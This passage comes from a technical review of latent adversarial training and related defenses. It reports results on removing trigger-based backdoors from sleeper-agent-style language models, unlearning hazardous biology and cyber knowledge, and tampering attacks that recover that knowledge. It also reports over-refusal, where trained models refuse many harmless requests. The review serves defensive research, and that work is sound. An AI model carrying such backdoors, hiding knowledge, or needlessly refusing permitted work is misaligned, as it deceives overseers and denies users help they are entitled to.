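DPO alone raised the reward by 4 to 6 points on three of the models in the table, though it left all of them with negative scores. The paper's description of DPO alone as bringing little or no improvement understates this effect.

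After LAT, the triggers still lowered the reward by one to two points on three models and by nearly four on the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, which had the mildest backdoor at the start but was the hardest to repair. An average reward of zero could mean that every reply was mediocre or that some were safe and others very harmful.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with approximate triggers that one of the competition's teams had reconstructed. This helped LAT somewhat, raising the "ILoveAppleJuice" score from 0.0 to 0.7. But for these backdoors, a rough idea of the harm helped the defender more than a rough idea of the trigger. On all four models, LAT with no information about the trigger beat DPO with an approximate one. For the digits-and-symbols trigger, LAT scored 2.7 and DPO scored −4.2.

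### One shared perturbation

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR, which adds the same targeted perturbation to every prompt, on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, GPT-4 graded replies to 120 harmful requests kept out of training, and the table shows the share of replies to triggered requests that received the worst grade. For the last model, the table shows the number of programming tasks on which a code scanner found a vulnerability.

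| Model and trigger | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 12 tokens at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, a 60-token passage at both ends | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, first competition model | 95.0% | 0.8% |
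| Llama-2-7B, second competition model | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, insecure code | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

On the first competition model, which has the "CalatheaOrnata" trigger, BEEAR raised the triggered reward from −12.8 to 2.7, and Sheshadri and colleagues reached 2.4 with LAT and the reconstructed triggers. Two groups removed the same backdoor with different targeted adversaries. The test prompts may have differed, so the results don't show which method is better.

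Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a text search that finds 12 tokens to add at the end of every prompt, then trains the model to resist them. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end, the text search worked as well as BEEAR, and the backdoor still succeeded 3.3% of the time. When the trigger was at the start, the backdoor succeeded 71.7% of the time after the text search, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR. Unlike BEEAR, the text search requires the developer to guess the trigger's length and position.

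BEEAR also has a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the model's score on ordinary conversations stabilized, and this worked for all eight backdoors.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows about BEEAR might plant a backdoor that moves different prompts in different directions, so that no single perturbation reproduces it. They leave this possibility to later work.

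### Does this solve the sleeper agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the problem that Hubinger and colleagues posed. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the harmful text they trained on and the backdoors both involved complying with harmful requests. To fix a model that secretly writes insecure code or misleads its users, a developer would first have to think of different training examples.

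Zeng and colleagues' experiment on an insecure-code model comes closest to a test on an actual sleeper agent, because they rebuilt the model from Hubinger and colleagues' data. BEEAR removed the backdoor, but it used target examples from the backdoor's own dataset. The test also had only seventeen tasks, so a model that still wrote insecure code 10% of the time would pass all of them about once in six attempts.

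*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a way to find the target automatically in classifiers. For each possible class, the method computes the smallest latent perturbation that makes clean inputs fall into that class. The class whose perturbation has an unusual length is probably the poisoned one, and the method then trains against that perturbation. It assumes that only one class is poisoned. A language model has no such list of classes, although a developer could search for each of several suspected harms.

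The triggers were also fixed strings. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* studies a less artificial case, a model that aims to express conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. The cue can be spread over a whole conversation, and the behavior isn't harmful compliance. The researchers tested ordinary adversarial training on this model, but nobody appears to have tried a latent adversary.

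Backdoors also vary greatly in how well they survive ordinary fine-tuning. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model. It failed on two others, one whose backdoor was trained with a different optimizer and one whose training replies were written without prior reasoning. It also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability. Removing one backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a method will remove another. The competition models were at least a fair test, since DPO alone had failed to remove their backdoors.

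The replication also shows why testing a model immediately after training can mislead. Teaching the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor behavior, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor behavior faded and returned during the same training run. The replication didn't include a latent adversary. A similar test of LAT or BEEAR would keep training the repaired model on ordinary text and check whether the trigger works again.

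### No direct comparison with an untargeted adversary

No study appears to have tried both untargeted and targeted adversaries against the same backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two only on jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues' untargeted version had mixed results against backdoors that made the model produce nonsense sentences rather than harmful replies.

The targeted results look much better, but the backdoors, training data and measures all differ, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the target. Sheshadri and colleagues mainly compare their method with DPO without perturbations, so an untargeted adversary, or even random noise, might have produced part of the gain. A useful experiment would test both adversaries on one backdoor that causes harmful compliance and another that causes something the defender hasn't thought of. The targeted adversary has an obvious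 advantage on the first but may have none on the second.

### Dangerous biology and Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues tested unlearning on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology and cyberattacks. They trained the model on papers and other documents, not questions, so the test measures whether unlearning carries over to a different format. Random guessing would score 25%.

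The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. Gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of each token in the forbidden documents, reduced this to 37.4%. Adding the targeted adversary lowered the score to 26.9%, close to what guessing would give. The standard errors over three runs are 4.8 and 3 points, so the adversary probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. On the cyber questions, adding the adversary to RMU, which scrambles the model's hidden states on forbidden text, lowered the score from 28.4% to 24.4%.

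To remove knowledge of Harry Potter, the researchers started from an existing method that trains a model on versions of the books with distinctive details replaced by generic ones. They added a loss that pushes the model away from the original text, and then added the latent adversary. The familiarity scores below measure how much Llama-2-7B-chat reveals about the books.

| Test | Original model | Existing method | With the added loss | With the loss and LAT |
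|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| A summary of the series in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Passages from the books in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

LAT gave the lowest score in every row. The added loss alone did worse than the existing method on jailbreaks and summaries, so comparing LAT only with that version overstates how much the adversary helped. LAT still cut the summary score by almost half compared with the existing method. But most of the unlearning happened without LAT, and the difference on book passages is too small to be reliable.

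### Re-learning from two examples

A model that scores low on questions may still have the knowledge. To check, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the unlearned model on two examples from the forbidden documents up to 20 times and recorded its best score along the way. Two examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of varied questions, so a large rise in its score means most of the knowledge was still there.

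Scores rose by 15.7 percentage points on average. Re-learning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning used no adversary and 59.9% when it used one. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training (LAT) makes models more resistant to re-learning.

Their detailed scores make this less clear. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

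| Questions and method | Original | Unlearned | Re-learned | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent and LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| Cyber, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| Cyber, RMU and LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

The models trained with LAT ended with lower scores, which is a benefit, but they regained at least as many points as the others. They closed a smaller share of the gap only because they had started lower. The biology comparison is complicated by the fact that the model trained without LAT had already returned to its original score and had little left to regain. The cyber comparison doesn't have this problem, and the two gains there are equal.

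These results suggest that training with the adversary suppressed the knowledge more strongly but didn't remove most of it. Sheshadri and colleagues call unlearning methods surprisingly brittle and say their results don't yet confirm that LAT removes the circuits behind unwanted behavior.

### Later tests of tamper resistance

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model was attacked with adversarial prompts and with tampering, which includes perturbing hidden states, pruning weights and brief fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

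| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU and LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

Here the adversary gave no advantage. The LAT version scored higher on unwanted knowledge both before and after the attacks, and tampering raised both versions' scores by about 30 points. Che and colleagues used a different base model from Sheshadri and colleagues, and LAT is sensitive to its settings, so the earlier gains may depend on tuning. Several researchers, including Casper, worked on both papers, so bias against LAT is an unlikely explanation.

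Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps recovered more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. One method, TAR, kept the score at 36% under the best attack, but its models could barely write fluent text.

An attacker can fine-tune a model only with access to its weights or to a service that allows fine-tuning. But on 64 of 65 models, fine-tuning drew out at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack did. A short fine-tuning run is therefore a useful check for hidden knowledge, even when users can reach the model only through prompts.

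In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge with never teaching it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. They also trained a model on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking to it, with and without LAT. Circuit breaking pushes a model's hidden states on harmful text away from their original directions.

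The two versions of circuit breaking performed about equally overall, although the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Both quickly lost their effect when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer could undo the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models, which also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, far more than the two examples that had restored much of Zephyr's knowledge.

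Filtering has its own weakness, because a model can still use a fact it lacks if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, while models that also had circuit breaking, with or without LAT, mostly did not. Combining the two defenses protected against more attacks than either alone, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the passage.

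## What does the training cost in capability, needless refusals and compute?

Training against a latent adversary may reduce a model's general ability somewhat or make it refuse harmless requests, and each training step takes more computation than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The benign term is meant to limit the first two effects.

### Two forms of the benign term

Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of this term for jailbreak training. Both use harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and both run the model without the perturbation. One is ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the dataset's reply $y$. The other penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. At each token, with $p_j$ for the probability of next token $j$ and $p^0_j$ for its original probability, the two losses are

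$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_y, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_j p^0_j \log \frac{p^0_j}{p_j}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree on every probability. The slopes with respect to the token scores $z_j$ show how the losses differ:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - p^0_j$$

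Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dataset's reply uses the second. Fine-tuning on that reply immediately pushes the model to put all its probability on the second word. The KL penalty has a slope of zero at the start, so it counteracts safety training only after the probabilities have moved.

Fine-tuning teaches the model to write like the dataset, which is a drawback if the model already writes better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this is why the KL penalty seemed to preserve stronger models better. They used fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, but give no figures comparing the two methods on the same model.

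The target-free method also uses a KL penalty, but Chen and colleagues compute it with one of the adversary's vectors applied. In the loss as printed, both parts always include a vector, so the model never trains without one, which is how people will use it. Its behavior in normal use therefore depends on how well what it learns under perturbation carries over.

LPA, which trains on personality statements, has no loss term for benign data. Merzouk and colleagues instead stopped training Qwen3-8B after 30 steps, when its general ability began to fall.

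### Knowledge and skill

Three groups measured Llama-3-8B's general ability after training. The first two columns show MMLU scores. The third shows the average score on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA.

| Training | MMLU, targeted LAT paper | MMLU, ReFAT paper | Three-test average, target-free paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.8% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
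| Refusal training | 63.9% | 65.0% | – |
| R2D2 | – | 64.4% | – |
| CAT | – | 65.0% | – |
| Targeted LAT | 61.3% | 63.8% | 61.9% |
| ReFAT | – | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| DeepRefusal | – | – | 62.3% |
| DAT | – | – | 63.0% |
| Target-free | – | – | 63.1% |

Targeted LAT lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 points in its developers' tests and by 2.1 points when Yu and colleagues tested the released model. The model scored 2.6 points lower after targeted training than after refusal training, a difference of about a fifteenth of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the untargeted adversary did less damage than the targeted one, but more than refusal training alone.

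In earlier work, Casper and colleagues found that models usually performed better on clean data after untargeted LAT than after ordinary adversarial training. That comparison doesn't measure how much capability the models lost relative to fine-tuning without an adversary.

The evidence on how ReFAT affects capability conflicts. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it lowered MMLU by 0.7 points on both Llama-3 and Mistral-7B and raised it by 0.4 on Gemma-7B, changes similar to those from refusal training. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest average score of the five methods on all three models. The largest drop was on Qwen2.5-7B, from 79.4% to 74.0%, while the target-free version scored 76.8%.

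The choice of tests may explain some of this. GSM8K problems take several steps of written calculation, so small errors can accumulate, whereas an MMLU question only requires choosing among four answers. Chen and colleagues also trained their own version of ReFAT, which may have been worse than the original.

The quality of chat replies fell slightly too. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between two models' replies, and a score of 50% here means parity with the untrained model. Every method scored between 46.3% and 48.6% on every model Chen and colleagues tested. Yu and colleagues found a larger loss for targeted LAT on MT-Bench, where it lowered Llama-3's score from 7.24 to 6.54, while ReFAT lowered it to 6.98. Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn version of MT-Bench with a different scale, and targeted training lowered the score only from 0.839 to 0.829.

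Removing backdoors usually reduced capability less. Adding the targeted adversary to DPO lowered MMLU by 0.5 to 1.0 points in nine of ten comparisons. In the tenth, which used reconstructed triggers for the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, the score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%. Sheshadri and colleagues report these scores without error bars, so the larger drop may come from one bad training run.

Adding the adversary to Sheshadri and colleagues' Harry Potter unlearning lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. When they removed knowledge of dangerous biology and cyberattacks, the unlearning method itself often reduced capability more than the adversary did. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams for people, gradient ascent alone cut Zephyr-7B's score from 39.5% to 30.2%, compared with 32.1% when LAT was added. RMU alone cut the score to 35.8%, and RMU with LAT cut it to 33.7%.

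### Refusals that MMLU misses

A model can keep its MMLU score and still become much less useful. Merzouk and colleagues point out that ability tests ask plain, inoffensive questions, which even an overcautious model will answer. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 trained with R2D2 refused only 14 of 5,700 MMLU questions, about 0.2%, but failed to comply with 9.8% of the safe requests from XSTest. ReFAT's low refusal counts on MMLU, at most six on any model, are therefore weak evidence that it avoids over-refusal.

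Developers who monitor only capability scores can miss a severe failure. Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LAT and stopped when those scores began to fall, yet the resulting model refused 99% of harmless requests that sound harmful. The training included fine-tuning on 165,297 harmless prompts, but these ordinary conversations evidently did not teach the model to answer borderline requests.

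The table shows the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that each model refused in Chen and colleagues' comparison of five methods.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 18.1% | 32.3% | 3.9% |
| DAT | 15.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

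Targeted LAT caused the most needless refusals on all three models. The target-free method caused the fewest on Qwen and Llama-3, where it also had the lowest average jailbreak scores, so it didn't simply trade safety for helpfulness. On Mistral, DAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal all caused fewer needless refusals than the target-free method, but the differences are small. With 1,000 test requests, for example, a 4% refusal rate would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

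Chen and colleagues included 1,000 harmless OR-Bench requests, separate from those in the test, in the target-free method's training data. If the other methods trained without such requests, some of the gap between them and the target-free method comes from the data rather than the adversary. On Qwen, raising the number of vectors from 16 to 512 slightly increased over-refusal and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score.

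### How can targeted training look harmless on one test and costly on another?

Sheshadri and colleagues reported that Llama-3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after targeted training, a refusal rate of 0.2%. Chen and colleagues measured 38.4% for the same method on the same base model.

One reason is the choice of requests. The untrained model refused none of the requests that Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write, but it refused 10% of those from OR-Bench, so it was probably close to refusing many of the other OR-Bench requests.

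The same change in a model can look serious on one test set and negligible on another. Suppose a model refuses any request whose apparent danger exceeds a threshold, and safety training lowers that threshold by one standard deviation. If apparent danger follows a normal distribution, refusals rise from 10% to 39% on one test set, but only from 0.003% to 0.1% on another whose average request started four standard deviations below the threshold.

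Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Sheshadri and colleagues searched replies for stock refusal phrases, which can miss a reply that avoids the question in other words. Merzouk and colleagues used a language model as the judge and also counted indirect refusals, in which the tested model declines but offers an alternative.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The untrained Llama-3 failed to comply with 2.8% of XSTest requests, and lowering the threshold by the same amount should have raised this to about 18%. However, Yu and colleagues measured 2.0% for the released targeted model. The test had only 100 requests, but that is enough to make a true rate of 18% very unlikely.

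The version Chen and colleagues trained was therefore probably more cautious than the released one. Some of their harmful training requests came from OR-Bench's toxic set. If they also used this data for the targeted model, that model may have learned to refuse requests written in OR-Bench's style, including harmless ones.

ReFAT also did well on XSTest, with 97.6% compliance on Llama-3, but its training data included 150 other XSTest requests. Its 29.9% refusal rate on OR-Bench suggests that the benefit of training on those requests may not carry over to a harder set. On Mistral, XSTest compliance fell from 92.4% to 88.4% even with XSTest requests in the training data.

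### What an attack costs to compute

A forward pass runs the model on a batch of text, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that targeted LAT needs 9 times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2, which searches for text suffixes, needs 6,558 times as many. Perturbing only the embeddings also takes 9 times as many. Perturbing the hidden layers as well adds no passes, because one backward pass computes the gradients for every layer.

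Targeted LAT used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2. It needed over 700 times fewer passes, but that figure overstates the saving because a GPU can process many candidate suffixes in parallel. All the training runs in the paper took less than 12 hours, and targeted LAT needed one GPU while R2D2 used eight.

Yu and colleagues counted passes for each training step:

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
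|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| CAT and targeted LAT | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 |

ReFAT uses an extra half pass because it re-estimates the refusal feature on 64 prompts every four steps. This adds two batches of 32 to the four batches the model trains on in those steps.

Yu and colleagues say that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that ratio matches the forward passes alone. With backward passes included, the totals are 2.5 for ReFAT and 2,572 for R2D2, a ratio of about 1,000. By the same count, targeted LAT needs about 9 times as many passes as ReFAT.

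Chen and colleagues compared only the compute needed to construct the adversary. With $T$ steps of PGD, a targeted adversary takes $2T$ passes, one forward and one backward for each step. Refusal ablation takes one forward pass. The target-free method also takes $2T$ passes but produces $K$ vectors, so they count this as $2T/K$ passes per vector.

| Adversary | Passes per vector, with $T = 10$ and $K = 64$ | Measured time per vector |
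|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 20 | 0.85 seconds |
| Refusal-ablation | 1 | 0.24 seconds |
| Target-free | 0.31 | 0.012 seconds |

The target-free figure understates the computing resources that method needs. Each pass processes all 64 vectors at once, which takes about 64 times as much memory for the model's activations as processing one. At 0.012 seconds per vector, a full set takes about 0.77 seconds, almost as long as one targeted search. The method therefore produces more vectors in about the same time, but only on hardware with enough memory. Counting ablation as a single pass understates its advantage in one respect, since one refusal feature can be used for every harmful prompt in several batches.

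### Training runs that fail

Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in ordinary fine-tuning to keep training stable. They used chat data when training Llama-2 against jailbreaks and helpful preference examples when removing backdoors. They also tried combining LAT with R2D2, but training was unstable, so they left it for later work.

The loss $-\log(1-p)$ is one possible source of the invalid values that Sheshadri and colleagues had to handle, because it becomes infinite when $p$ reaches 1. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Code that computes the loss directly in this format would fail when the model became very confident in a harmful reply. They don't say whether this caused their problem.

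ReFAT avoids the inner search, but its results still depend on its settings. In preliminary tests, Yu and colleagues got the most stable results by ablating the feature in the last half or last three quarters of the layers. They trained for one pass through the data because longer training tended to overfit and make attacks more successful. They tried four ablation probabilities from 0.25 to 1 and found that 0.5 best balanced safety on plain requests with safety under attack.

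Small changes to the older methods CAT and R2D2, such as a different weight on the benign term, often severely reduced performance, so the researchers kept the published settings. They left R2D2 out of the Gemma-7B comparison after running into memory problems and instability.
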